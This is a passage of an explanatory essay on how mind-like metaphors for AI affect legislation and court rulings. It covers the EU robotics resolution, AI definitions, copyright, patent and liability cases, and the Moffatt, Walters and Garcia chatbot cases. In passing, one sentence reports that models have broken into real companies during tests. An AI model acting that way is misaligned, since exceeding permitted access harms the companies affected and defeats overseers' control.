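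The law firm HWL Ebsworth's *Legal issues raised by machine learning systems*, an article for lawyers in South Australia, has a similar weakness. It warns that neural networks mimic human decision-making only "in a very rudimentary way", but gives no such warning when it says that machine-learning systems "evolve as they learn from examples or experience". Both texts qualify the brain term but leave the mental term largely unqualified. Structure mapping predicts that readers' mistakes will be about correction and improvement, and neither text would do much to protect a legislator who relied on it from those mistakes. Two texts are too few to show how common this is.

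### "Electronic persons"

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose rules on liability for robots. Its resolution, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), is a rare chance to follow mental terms through an official argument. It begins with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague. *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026) argues that policymakers turn to familiar narratives when they face an uncertain technology, and the opening of the resolution fits that description. The argument about liability is more technical:

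1. Robots can now "learn from experience and take quasi-independent decisions", which makes them more like agents.
2. The more autonomous a robot is, the less anyone can regard it as a simple tool of its maker, owner or user.
3. Existing rules cover harm that someone can trace to a particular person who could have foreseen and avoided it.
4. A robot that learns from its own experience will behave in ways nobody can foresee, so the rules may not identify anyone who has to pay.
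5. The law may therefore need new principles, or even a new legal category for robots.

McDermott's test helps show which parts of this argument depend on a mental term. Suppose the Parliament had written that robots "do G0034", rather than that they learn and decide, and had added that nobody can predict the result. The fourth step would still raise a problem, because an injured person who has to prove that a product was defective, or that its maker was careless, would struggle to do so if nobody knew why the product did what it did.

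The second step would be much weaker. When an employee acts on her own initiative, people reasonably hold her responsible instead of whoever made her tools. A robot that does G0034, however, is still something a company built, sold and chose to switch on. Even the fourth step shows a gap only in rules that depend on fault or defect. The Parliament noted that the law could hold makers and users liable without fault (strict liability), and that a victim would then have to prove only the damage and its cause.

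The Parliament defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to make decisions and carry them out "independently of external control or influence". In *Legal Status of Robots* (RENFORCE Blog, 2018), a participant in a Utrecht University seminar objects that this definition could describe the Game of Life, a simple program in which squares on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules. It is also unclear how a robot that somebody built can be free of external influence. The Parliament partly anticipated the objection by adding that autonomy is "of a purely technological nature", but it then used autonomy to argue about responsibility, where the word's everyday meaning matters most.

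The Parliament's requests were more cautious than its reasoning. It listed six options for the Commission to study, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and limited liability for companies that paid into such a fund. The last option was to create, "in the long run", a legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. The Parliament wrote that, for the present, responsibility must lie with a human. In the liability passage of an annex with recommendations for the new law, it called for insurance and a fund but didn't mention electronic persons.

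The Parliament also drew two different conclusions about responsibility from the word "learning." In one paragraph, it cites a robot's ability to learn as a reason to doubt that the existing rules can identify a responsible human. In another, it says the trainer's responsibility increases with the robot's learning capability and the length of its training. In the annex, it advises legislators to consult a European research project "dedicated to robotics and neuroscience" before deciding who is liable. It gives no reason for including neuroscience, which has little bearing on who should pay for an injury.

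Electronic personhood would have made little practical difference without money to pay claims. A worker injured by a warehouse robot might be owed €500,000. If the robot is the only party liable and its fund holds €200,000, the worker goes without the other €300,000. The Parliament insisted that victims should not receive less because a non-human agent had harmed them. To ensure that, somebody would have to fund or insure the robot fully, and the other options on the list could achieve this without making it a person.

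Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter in March 2018 against giving robots legal personality. More than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics had signed it by April, according to *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018), and 257 had signed by June, according to RENFORCE Blog. The letter called the proposal "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". It argued that neither existing model of legal personality would solve the liability problem, as summarised in Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019). A robot with the status of a natural person might acquire human rights. The company model would not work either, because a company has people who run it and can answer for it, and a robot would not.

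The letter also said that the Parliament had gone wrong by relying on a view of robots distorted by science fiction and "sensational press announcements" and, as The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* reported, on "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities" of robots. Critics of mental terms fear this effect. Dozens of experts vouched for it here, but they inferred it from the resolution and did not ask the members who voted for the resolution. Those members also had ordinary legal reasons to worry about proof. Cuddy, too, overstated the facts by writing of "plans to grant robots legal status" when the Parliament had asked for a study of the idea.

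The 2018 letter's point about capabilities is much weaker in 2026, because AI systems can do far more than they could then. Its objection to personhood holds up better, because a more capable robot can cause more expensive damage but still has no money of its own to pay for it.

Electronic personhood did not become EU law. In another resolution on liability in October 2020, the Parliament wrote that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience, and the EU later extended its Product Liability Directive to software. The argument from learning and autonomy persuaded the Parliament to ask for a study but failed once lawyers and engineers had time to examine it. A regulator who must decide on a product within weeks may not be able to scrutinize such an argument as closely.

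### Which words decide what counts as AI

Laws on AI have to define it, and "intelligence" is itself a mental term. In 2018 the European Commission described AI as systems that "display intelligent behaviour". In *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?*, written for the European Parliament's research service, Philip Boucher (2021) thinks this would be too ambiguous for a legal text, because judging a technology by how intelligent it seems could cover anything from thermostats to "terminators". The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act avoided the problem by listing techniques, including machine learning, expert systems (programs in which people write their knowledge as rules) and statistics.

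The US Congress defined AI partly by comparison with humans in its defence authorisation act for 2019. The definition offers five alternative descriptions, and a system has to fit only one. One description covers systems "designed to think or act like a human" and gives neural networks as an example. Read literally, this puts a small neural network that reads postcodes in the same category as machines designed to think. The postcode reader also fits another description well enough, which covers any system that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data, so deleting "think" would have changed the status of few systems.

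The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wrote the definition of AI that has influenced lawmakers most. Its 2019 version described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". In 2023 the OECD replaced that phrase with "explicit or implicit objectives". It also wrote that a system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, added "content" to the list of outputs, and noted that some systems adapt after release.

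The OECD's revised definition fits modern language models better, since nobody writes down a separate objective for each thing such a model can do. It also removes the only mention of humans. Critics who worry that descriptions of AI leave out the people responsible for it could object, but the definition imposes no duties, so the change relieves nobody of responsibility. Whether the change matters depends on the laws that adopt the definition.

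The EU's AI Act defines AI systems using the terms "infers", "autonomy" and "adaptiveness", of which "infers" most distinguishes AI from other software. In everyday use, to infer is to draw a conclusion from evidence, while engineers use "inference" to mean running a finished model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines give the word a third meaning that includes the building phase, when developers derive a model from data or encoded knowledge. The Act's preamble adds that the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". These mental terms help mark a legal boundary, and an official who applied them in their everyday sense could misclassify a product.

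The guidelines reduce that danger by giving examples of techniques. The table shows how the 2021 draft and the final rules would apply to five programs that the benefits agency might use to flag suspicious claims. No court has ruled on these cases, so the answers are interpretations of the texts.

| Program | AI under the 2021 draft? | AI under the Act and guidelines? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff write a rule to flag any claim whose declared income differs from tax records by 10% | Possibly, as an expert system | No |
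| Flags any claim far above last year's average | Yes, as statistics | Probably not |
| Logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, fitted to past claims | Yes | Unclear |
| Neural network fitted to past claims, then fixed | Yes | Yes |
| Neural network that keeps updating from new claims | Yes | Yes, with an extra duty |

Logistic regression is the difficult case. The guidelines acknowledge that it can infer, but they exclude it in at least some uses on the grounds that it is long established and doesn't go beyond basic data processing. So a system may infer in the ordinary sense and still not count as AI.

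A brain term could also do the most harm when applied to logistic regression, which does the same calculation as a single artificial neuron that converts its total into a probability. Vendors could therefore truthfully describe the agency's program as either a statistical formula or a one-neuron neural network. A regulator who classified the program differently depending on the description would be showing a pure framing effect, with legal consequences. Nobody seems to have tested whether regulators would do this.

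"Autonomy" matters much less in the AI Act than in the 2017 resolution. The Act's definition of an AI system requires only that the system can operate with some independence from people, which excludes little except programs that need manual control throughout. The definition also mentions "adaptiveness", but this excludes nothing because it is optional. The Act gives duties to the providers that supply a system and the deployers that use it, and doesn't treat autonomy as a reason to hold anything other than a human or a company responsible.

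Under the EU AI Act, the heaviest duties depend mainly on what a system is for. The Act lists software that helps a public authority decide whether to grant or withdraw benefits as high-risk. Its provider must manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible, whether the software is marketed as "understanding documents" or "extracting data". The Act also requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, whatever made them trust it.

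The extra duty in the last row of the table does depend on the word "learn". High-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release must be built to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect its later inputs. Suppose the agency's program flags too many claims from one district. Caseworkers then investigate that district more closely and find more irregularities, which the program learns from. It will then flag the district even more often, although the residents may be no less honest than anyone else. A program with fixed weights can't reinforce its own bias in this way while it is in use.

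The word "learn" is useful in this rule because it separates systems that need different checks, and an inspector can find out whether a vendor updates the weights. Less careful uses of the word are riskier. Maas notes in LawAI's review that courts in many countries interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts had in mind. The phrase "learning, reasoning or modelling" leaves much more room for such a difference than "continue to learn after being placed on the market" does.

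The 2017 resolution lacked such care. Its main text lists the ability to learn as an optional feature of a "smart robot", but its annex includes that ability among the characteristics to consider without calling it optional. A company whose robot had fixed weights could not have been sure from the resolution whether the new rules would cover the robot.

Reed (2025), in *Human like or a tool?*, plans to compare human-like and tool metaphors in the AI Act and the US National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The American act has more obvious examples, since it defines AI systems as able to "perceive" their environments. Such a comparison can reveal what legislators took for granted. Finding out whether a metaphor affects anyone's obligations also requires deleting it and checking whether the law would then cover different systems or impose different duties.

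### Whether the law can do without mental imagery

Boucher lists several dangers of comparing machines with minds. People may give AI tasks it can't do, or blame the machine instead of whoever delegated the task. He wants policymakers to rely less on words such as "intelligence" and "trust". He thinks even "trustworthy AI", a common phrase in European policy, gives the technology a human quality. Dorsch and Deroy's finding that readers credited "trustworthy" AI with more goodwill partly supports him.

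Novelli, Floridi and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial in “Artificial Intelligence”*, are more tolerant of metaphor. They argue that human thought depends on imaginative patterns, so lawyers will always use some to make sense of a new technology, and that this is not a failure of method. But these patterns affect which risks lawmakers notice and whom they put in charge, and early choices limit later ones. Novelli and colleagues therefore object to particular images and concentrate on three.

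The word "intelligence" encourages people to personify AI and assume that it has agency. Novelli and colleagues would instead describe AI's output as a simulation of linguistic competence, which is much narrower than intelligence. This description might correct an official who expects a chatbot to have common sense. But it is risky in 2026, when models also find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. An official who thinks models only simulate linguistic competence could underestimate them as badly as one who thinks of them as autocomplete.

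Their objection to "black box" is stronger. The phrase describes AI as a sealed container, so people look for the cause of a failure inside the model and forget those who built and deployed it. An inspector who demanded an explanation of the model's weights would learn nothing about a manager's decision to lower the score at which the benefits agency stops payments. Because "black box" refers to neither a brain nor a mind, a regulator could remove every human-like word from a report and still look for the cause in the wrong place.

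"Hallucination", the usual word for a model's confident invention of facts, comes from psychiatry, where it means a symptom that nobody chose. Novelli and colleagues argue that many of a model's errors are foreseeable results of deliberate design choices, and they propose calling them "deferential hazards" instead. "Hazard" is a good choice because safety regulators already expect companies to identify and control hazards. "Deferential" is less helpful because giving way to others is another human trait, and readers can't easily tell whether the model is deferring to the user or the user to the model.

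Novelli and colleagues use cognitive linguistics, which studies how language reflects patterns of thought. Like Lakoff and Johnson's work, this approach can't measure how many decisions would have been different without a particular metaphor. The claim that early metaphors limit later choices has some historical support. LawAI's review describes how the US military came to treat the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. This expanded the military's role in computer security and supported the creation of US Cyber Command, whose staff and budget would remain even if a better metaphor were adopted.

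Technical wording that doesn't compare machines to minds can also commit lawmakers to a mistake. In the 1990s, US export controls on "high-performance computers" used fixed thresholds of computing power. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so limits meant for exceptional machines came to cover common ones. The review cites these controls as a case of treating a technology as far too static.

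## Courts and liability law

Judges have to publish their reasons, so anyone can check whether a ruling depends on a metaphor. One way, adapted from McDermott's test, is to replace the metaphor with a technical description of the system and see whether the judge's reasoning still supports the result. If it does, the reasoning doesn't depend on the metaphor. But the test covers only what the judge wrote down. Few people in the crime experiments noticed that a metaphor had influenced them, and the word "learns" could likewise sway a judge who never mentions it.

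### Letters, postcards and robots

In *Robots as Legal Metaphors* (2016), the legal scholar Ryan Calo points out that a judge's choice of comparison can decide a case. Email gets more protection from police searches if the judge compares it to a sealed letter than to a postcard. The paper is mainly about judges who compare people to robots, usually to mean that a person acted without any judgement of his own. Calo thinks this picture of a robot as a tool that only follows its programming is increasingly out of date.

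*Robots in American Law* describes a Maryland tax case from the 1980s about a restaurant where mechanical animals moved and sang. The tax depended on whether customers were watching a performance. The court decided that a pre-programmed robot can't perform because it can't be spontaneous. That reasoning holds up well if "robot" is replaced with "puppets that move in time with a recording". But a later court that read the case as saying robots are never spontaneous would be wrong about a system that composes a new song for each table.

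In *How Should the Law Think About Robots?* (2013), the law professor Neil Richards and the roboticist William Smart warn against the "android fallacy", which means treating a robot as a kind of person, especially when it looks like one. They want lawmakers to think of robots as tools. To show how long a bad comparison can last, they cite a 1928 case in which the US Supreme Court treated a search as a physical intrusion and so let federal agents tap telephones without a warrant. The Court did not abandon that view until 1967.

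Calling AI a "tool" is also a comparison. It suggests that a person or company is responsible for what the machine does, which is still the law almost everywhere. A judge can accept this without accepting the word's other suggestion, that the machine does what its user expects. That assumption was safer in 2013 than it is now that models have broken into real companies during tests.

### Does a model read like a person?

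American copyright law permits some copying without the owner's permission as "fair use". Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work. In one week of June 2025, two judges of the US District Court for the Northern District of California applied these factors to the training of language models.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), three authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), thirteen authors sued over Meta's Llama models. Both judges ruled that the training was fair use on the evidence they had, but they disagreed about whether a model is like a reader.

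In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup described training in technical terms as mapping statistical relationships between fragments of text. He also compared the models to a reader who hopes to become a writer. He wrote that people memorise books and draw on them for years, and that it would be unthinkable to charge them each time.

Alsup's conclusion on the first factor, the purpose of the copying, can be reached without comparing training to human reading. In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison. He described training as removing a word from a text, predicting it, adjusting the model according to the result, and repeating this billions or trillions of times, and he added, "This is not how a human reads a book." He still found Meta's purpose "highly transformative", meaning very different from the purpose of the books, because people read novels for entertainment or education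 and use Llama to edit emails or write code.

On the fourth factor, harm to the market, the plaintiffs in *Bartz* argued that models would produce an explosion of competing works. Alsup replied that they might as well complain about "training schoolchildren to write well". Part of his reply is purely legal, since copyright doesn't protect authors from competition as such. But without the comparison to schoolchildren, he would have had to explain why a program that lets anyone produce a competing book in minutes is no worse for authors than ordinary competition.

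Suppose a school produces 20 novelists who each publish a book every two years. Authors then face ten more competing books a year. If 100,000 people each use a model to produce one book a year, authors face 100,000 more. Comparing model training to teaching writers recognizes that both create competition but ignores how much, which matters most to the market. Chhabria made this objection, calling the analogy "inapt" and no reason to dismiss the most important factor in fair use. He thought training on protected books without permission would be illegal in most cases. Meta won because the thirteen authors suing it had presented no evidence that Llama's output would dilute the market for their books.

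The comparison with a human reader can also be used against AI companies. In *Bartz*, the authors were the first to argue that training a model was like training a person to read and write, and they concluded that they should be able to forbid it. In *Kadrey*, law professors supporting the authors argued that a model trains on a book much as a person reads one, so Meta's purpose was the same as any reader's and not transformative. Each side could use the metaphor because it doesn't determine which features of reading matter legally.

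Judge Chhabria wrote that models "learn to understand language" and have a "memory", but a few pages later he denied that they read as people do, so using mental terms did not commit him to the comparison. One judge's opinion can't show how such words affect judges generally, but it fits Bowdle and Gentner's account of how metaphors become technical terms through repeated use.

The US Copyright Office rejected the comparison between AI training and human learning in its May 2025 report on generative AI training. It reasoned that people retain only imperfect impressions of what they read, while developers train models on exact copies. The models can then produce text at superhuman speed and scale. The Office also pointed out that copyright law doesn't excuse everything people do to learn, so a student can't copy a whole library to educate herself.

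Alsup agreed with that last point. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and he refused to excuse the central library it built from them, since anyone who copies a textbook from a pirate site has infringed. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). The expensive part of the case was therefore about how the company obtained the books, and comparing the company to a human reader weakened its position on that question.

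### Does a model contain what it trained on?

LawAI's review describes a "battle of analogies" in American lawsuits against the makers of image generators. The artists who sued called the generators collage tools that store compressed copies of pictures and paste them together. Others replied that a generator is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture and keeps only the measurements. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether a model contains works from its training data and reached different conclusions.

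The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the music rights society GEMA showed that ChatGPT would reproduce them, sometimes exactly, in response to simple requests such as one for the chorus of "Atemlos". OpenAI objected that ChatGPT only strings together the most likely words. The court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this counted as copying, because the lyrics were physically fixed in the model and a user could retrieve them. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics were fixed only as probability values.

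Replacing "memorised" with "adjusted its weights so that a simple request produces the lyrics" leaves this reasoning intact and might even strengthen it. Taken literally, the metaphor would have helped OpenAI, because someone who knows a song by heart hasn't infringed anything until she performs it or writes it down. The court used "memorisation" in its technical sense, as the reproducible presence of training text in a model, and compared the lyrics with the output to show that it had occurred.

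The court also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers because OpenAI controlled the process that produced them. A user who deliberately provokes an infringing answer may take over that control, but one who types a simple request does not. This reasoning didn't require the court to decide whether ChatGPT was an author, a singer or a tool.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a London case, the picture agency Getty sued the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that any had taken place in Britain. It argued instead that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this. She held that training on Getty's pictures had altered the model's weights, but that the model didn't store the pictures and never had, so it wasn't a copy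 of them. Getty did win a narrow trade mark claim about its watermarks. The copyright reasoning is already in technical terms, so applying the replacement test would change little.

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. Getty argued that a model could count as an infringing copy of its pictures without containing them, and didn't claim that Stable Diffusion contained them. GEMA had evidence that the model in its case had output particular lyrics.

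A rough calculation suggests that both findings could be right about the same kind of system. Suppose a 4-gigabyte model is trained on 2 billion pictures. That is 2 bytes per picture, far too little to store one. But 1,000 pictures of 100 kilobytes each would need only 100 megabytes, or 2.5% of the model's size. A model could therefore reproduce a few works, such as those that occur often in the training data, and almost nothing of the rest. "Collage tool" would be a fair description of how it handles those few works, and "art inspector" of how it handles the others.

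The Munich court (LG München I, 2026) applied its approach to music in July 2026, in a case against the song generator Suno. Its order covers five pieces of music and the chorus of a sixth. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, which are compressed copies that lose some detail. The comparison fits songs that a user can get back out of the model, but it would be misleading as a description of the whole model, because a JPEG file gives back the picture its owner saved, while a model gives back only some of the works in its training data.

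The law is still unsettled. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the first Munich case as pending in the Higher Regional Court, and Getty took its claim to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. A case about Google's chatbot is also before the EU's highest court. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court has suggested Google could be liable for answers that infringe copyright.

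### Is a neural network a computer program?

The clearest example of a mental term changing a legal result is a British patent case. The company Emotional Perception AI applied for a patent on a neural network system that recommends music or other files likely to produce a similar emotional response. British law follows a European rule that excludes "programs for computers … as such" from patents, so the company wanted to show that a neural network isn't a program. The case went through four stages.

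| Decision | Is the network a program? | Does the exclusion block the patent? |
|---|---|---|
| Patent office, 2022 | Yes | Yes |
| High Court, 2023 | No | No |
| Court of Appeal, 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Supreme Court, 2026 | Yes | No |

Wolters Kluwer's *Emotionally Yours* sets out the High Court's reasoning. Sir Anthony Mann accepted that a person had written the software that started the training, but he held that the programming ended there, because the network had then "trained itself" and its working layers were created "by the ANN [artificial neural network] itself". He concluded that the trained network wasn't a program, since no programmer had given it its instructions.

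This argument fails the replacement test. Without the metaphor, it would read: "A program written by a person adjusted the weights using a method that the person chose." That wording makes it hard to see where programming ended. Wolters Kluwer makes a similar criticism, that automated training is still the result of deliberate programming. A person who trains herself decides what to practise and when to stop, and the words "trained itself" implied that the network had some of that independence.

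In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Birss took the plainer view that the weights are "a set of instructions for a computer to do something", as Kluwer Patent Blog's *An emotional roller coaster* (2024) reports. A weight of 0.8, for example, instructs the computer to multiply an input by 0.8. According to Bird & Bird's *AI Is Just a Computer Program After All*, he answered the point that no human had chosen the weights by saying that ordinary software usually reaches its final form through a computer too. A program called a compiler translates the programmer's code into instructions the machine can follow.

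In February 2026, the UK Supreme Court held in *Emotional Perception AI Limited (Appellant) v Comptroller General of Patents* that a neural network is a program. The official summary introduces a neural network as "a model inspired by the human brain", but the judges relied on the patent office's description of an abstract model that applies weights, biases and other mathematical operations to numbers. They reasoned that the network can't itself be hardware, because people can run the same network on different kinds of hardware, and that it is a set of instructions for manipulating data.

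The company won anyway, because the Supreme Court abandoned the test that British courts had used for 20 years and adopted the European Patent Office's approach. Under that approach, a claim escapes the exclusion if it involves any physical hardware, however ordinary. The company's network passed because all networks run on hardware. The court then sent the application back to the patent office to consider the remaining requirements, including whether the invention was new and not obvious. Getting the technical description right therefore didn't decide who won, since the result depended on a hardware rule unrelated to brains.

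### Can a machine be an inventor?

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents in several countries on a food container and a flashing light, and named his AI system DABUS as the inventor. DABUS stands for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience", a name McDermott would probably have called a wishful mnemonic.

In 2022, the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled that Stephen Thaler could not name his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor on patent applications. The UK Supreme Court ruled the same way in 2023. Both courts relied on the wording of patent statutes, which require an inventor to be a human being, and neither had to decide whether DABUS was intelligent or creative. Describing DABUS as "a program that produced the design of a food container" would not have changed the result.

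A trial judge in Australia, Justice Jonathan Beach, had ruled for Thaler in 2021, the kind of decision that worried Fitzgerald in his study of Australian law journals. Beach argued partly from grammar that "inventor" is a noun for whatever does the inventing, just as a dishwasher can be a machine that washes dishes. This argument uses no mental metaphor and so passes the replacement test, but it is still weak, because patent law gives inventors legal rights and a dishwasher gets none over the dishes it washes. Beach also asked, "We are both created and create. Why cannot our own creations also create?" That question depends on "create" meaning the same thing for people and programs. An appeal court overturned his ruling in 2022.

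Thaler's description of DABUS probably hurt his patent applications. The UK Supreme Court observed that the outcome might well have been different if he had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool. He insisted that he was not the inventor, which left the applications without an inventor.

Thaler also lost a copyright claim to a picture he said another of his systems had made. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), an American appeals court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author, partly because the Act bases the length of protection on the author's lifetime and refers to an author's heirs and nationality, none of which a machine has. Mills reports that the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

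### "Responsible for its own actions"

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline didn't actually give refunds for completed trips, as another page of its website explained. When Air Canada refused to pay, Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

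In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity "responsible for its own actions". It called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. Many later accounts attribute the separate-entity claim to the airline itself, although the tribunal inferred it from the airline's argument.

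The tribunal more or less performed the replacement test by treating the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website. It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether the information comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. If the chatbot is described as "software that displays text on the airline's site", there is no one to blame but the airline.

Taking the metaphor literally wouldn't have helped Air Canada, because an airline would ordinarily be liable if a human employee gave Moffatt the same advice at a ticket desk. To avoid liability, Air Canada needed the chatbot to be something like an independent business that gave advice on its own behalf. Critics of mental terms worry that companies will blame their machines to avoid responsibility. Air Canada tried to do this, but its argument failed at the first hearing, in a small-claims tribunal, over a few hundred dollars.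 The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but someone would probably cite it if another company made the same argument now.

### An error called a hallucination

Novelli and colleagues worry that "hallucination" makes a model's false statements sound like a symptom that nobody chose. *Walters v. OpenAI*, a 2025 decision by a Georgia state trial court, was an early test of whether the word protects a company from a defamation claim. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The summary included the false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host who later sued OpenAI for defamation, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit Riehl had asked about.

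OpenAI won for several reasons, each enough to defeat at least part of the claim:

1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as a statement of fact. OpenAI warned users about false answers, ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link he gave it, and he soon found out that the accusation was untrue.
2. Walters didn't show that OpenAI had been careless, or that it had known this statement was false.
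3. He hadn't suffered any harm, because Riehl didn't believe the statement or publish it.

Replacing "hallucinated" with "generated a false accusation, as its maker had warned it sometimes would" leaves all three reasons intact. The plainer wording does make one of Walters's arguments sound better. He argued that it was careless to release a system known to make up damaging statements about people. The court answered that this would make OpenAI liable for any error, however much care it had taken to prevent errors. That answer depends on the legal meaning of negligence, not on the psychiatric term.

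The first and third reasons depended heavily on Riehl's scepticism. A court would face a much harder case if an employer rejected a job applicant after reading a similar accusation. The warnings might matter less because the employer had relied on the answer, and the applicant could point to a lost job.

### A chatbot as a product

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested a different description of a chatbot, as a product. Fourteen-year-old Sewell Setzer died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and others on several grounds, including product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defects in their products. The defendants argued that the app was a service and that the characters' words were speech protected by the US Constitution.

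In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for complaints about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. Replacing "character" and "companion" with "app that generates text in the style of a character" makes this distinction easier to draw, because the technical description separates what the company built from what a particular conversation contained. Garcia's complaint was partly about human-like design, so the ruling contains little about how the company described the app.

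Conway was not prepared at that stage to treat the output as protected speech. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" (large language model) were speech. "Strung together" suggests that nobody meant anything by the arrangement of the words. More fully, the model calculates likely next words after its developers have trained it to prefer some kinds of answer to others. Those preferences may or may not express something the developers wanted to convey, so the fuller description doesn't settle whether the output is speech. Conway also left that question open, since she was deciding only whether the case could proceed.

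OpenAI gave nearly the same description in Munich, where it said that ChatGPT strings together likely words and so doesn't store lyrics. A company that uses this description to deny copying may find it awkward to argue elsewhere that the output is protected speech. The defendants in *Garcia* agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case won't produce an appeal ruling on either question.

### Search engine or author?

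In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 could decide many cases like *Walters*. It protects online services from liability for information that someone else has provided. According to LawAI's review, a chatbot might share this protection if courts compare it to a search engine. If they regard it as producing its own content, the company behind it would be an "information content provider" and could be liable for false or illegal answers.

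Courts have chosen such comparisons before. In the mid-2000s, the review notes, American judges compared search results to newspaper editorials in disputes over censorship. In 2023 the US Supreme Court could have decided how Section 230 applies to recommendation systems, but it resolved two cases without doing so. In a non-binding remark during argument in one of them, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI can generate poetry and other content that goes beyond selecting what others wrote, and he assumed that the law wouldn't protect it.

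Most of this battle could be avoided by reading the statute. It defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A court can apply that to what the system did in a particular answer:

| What the chatbot did | Who provided the information? |
|---|---|
| Quoted a sentence from a newspaper's website and linked to it | Mostly the newspaper |
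| Summarised the article and added a false detail | The newspaper for the accurate part, and probably the chatbot's maker for the false detail |
| Generated an accusation that appears in no source | Very likely the chatbot's maker |

These answers are interpretations, and a company could still argue that the user "developed" the information by asking for it. The same chatbot can produce all three kinds of output in one conversation. "Search engine" fits the first row and "author" fits the third, so a court that applied either comparison to the whole product would get some answers wrong.

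### "Continue to learn" as a reason for liability

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

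In judging this, courts must consider all the circumstances listed in the directive and any others that are relevant, including the effect of any ability to "continue to learn or acquire new features" after the product goes on sale. According to the preamble, people can expect a product's software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour, and a manufacturer whose design allows unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

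Replacing "continue to learn" with "keep changing its weights" would hardly alter the rule, and the same is true of the similar words in the AI Act. A robot with fixed weights can't continue to learn, even if its maker advertises that it can, but the maker may still be liable for dangerous software updates or for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

The directive also treats a learning robot's unpredictability as a reason to hold the manufacturer liable, whereas the European Parliament's 2017 resolution saw it as a reason why nobody might be legally liable. Suppose a warehouse robot leaves the factory with a safe speed limit, adjusts its weights during use, begins to take corners too fast, and injures a worker. If a court finds the robot defective, the worker can claim full compensation from the manufacturer without the robot needing a legal status or fund of its own.

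The manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software or updates still under its control. The directive is less clear about cases where a robot learns entirely on the customer's premises and the manufacturer can no longer change it. The preamble suggests that the manufacturer stays liable, but a preamble only guides interpretation, and no court has yet applied the directive to such a case.

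The new rules ease the problem of proof that worried the Parliament. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the damage, a court must presume the point once the injured person shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise. A court can apply this rule without deciding whether the product thinks.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial losses. A family whose benefits stopped because software wrongly flagged its claim would generally have to use other laws to recover the money.

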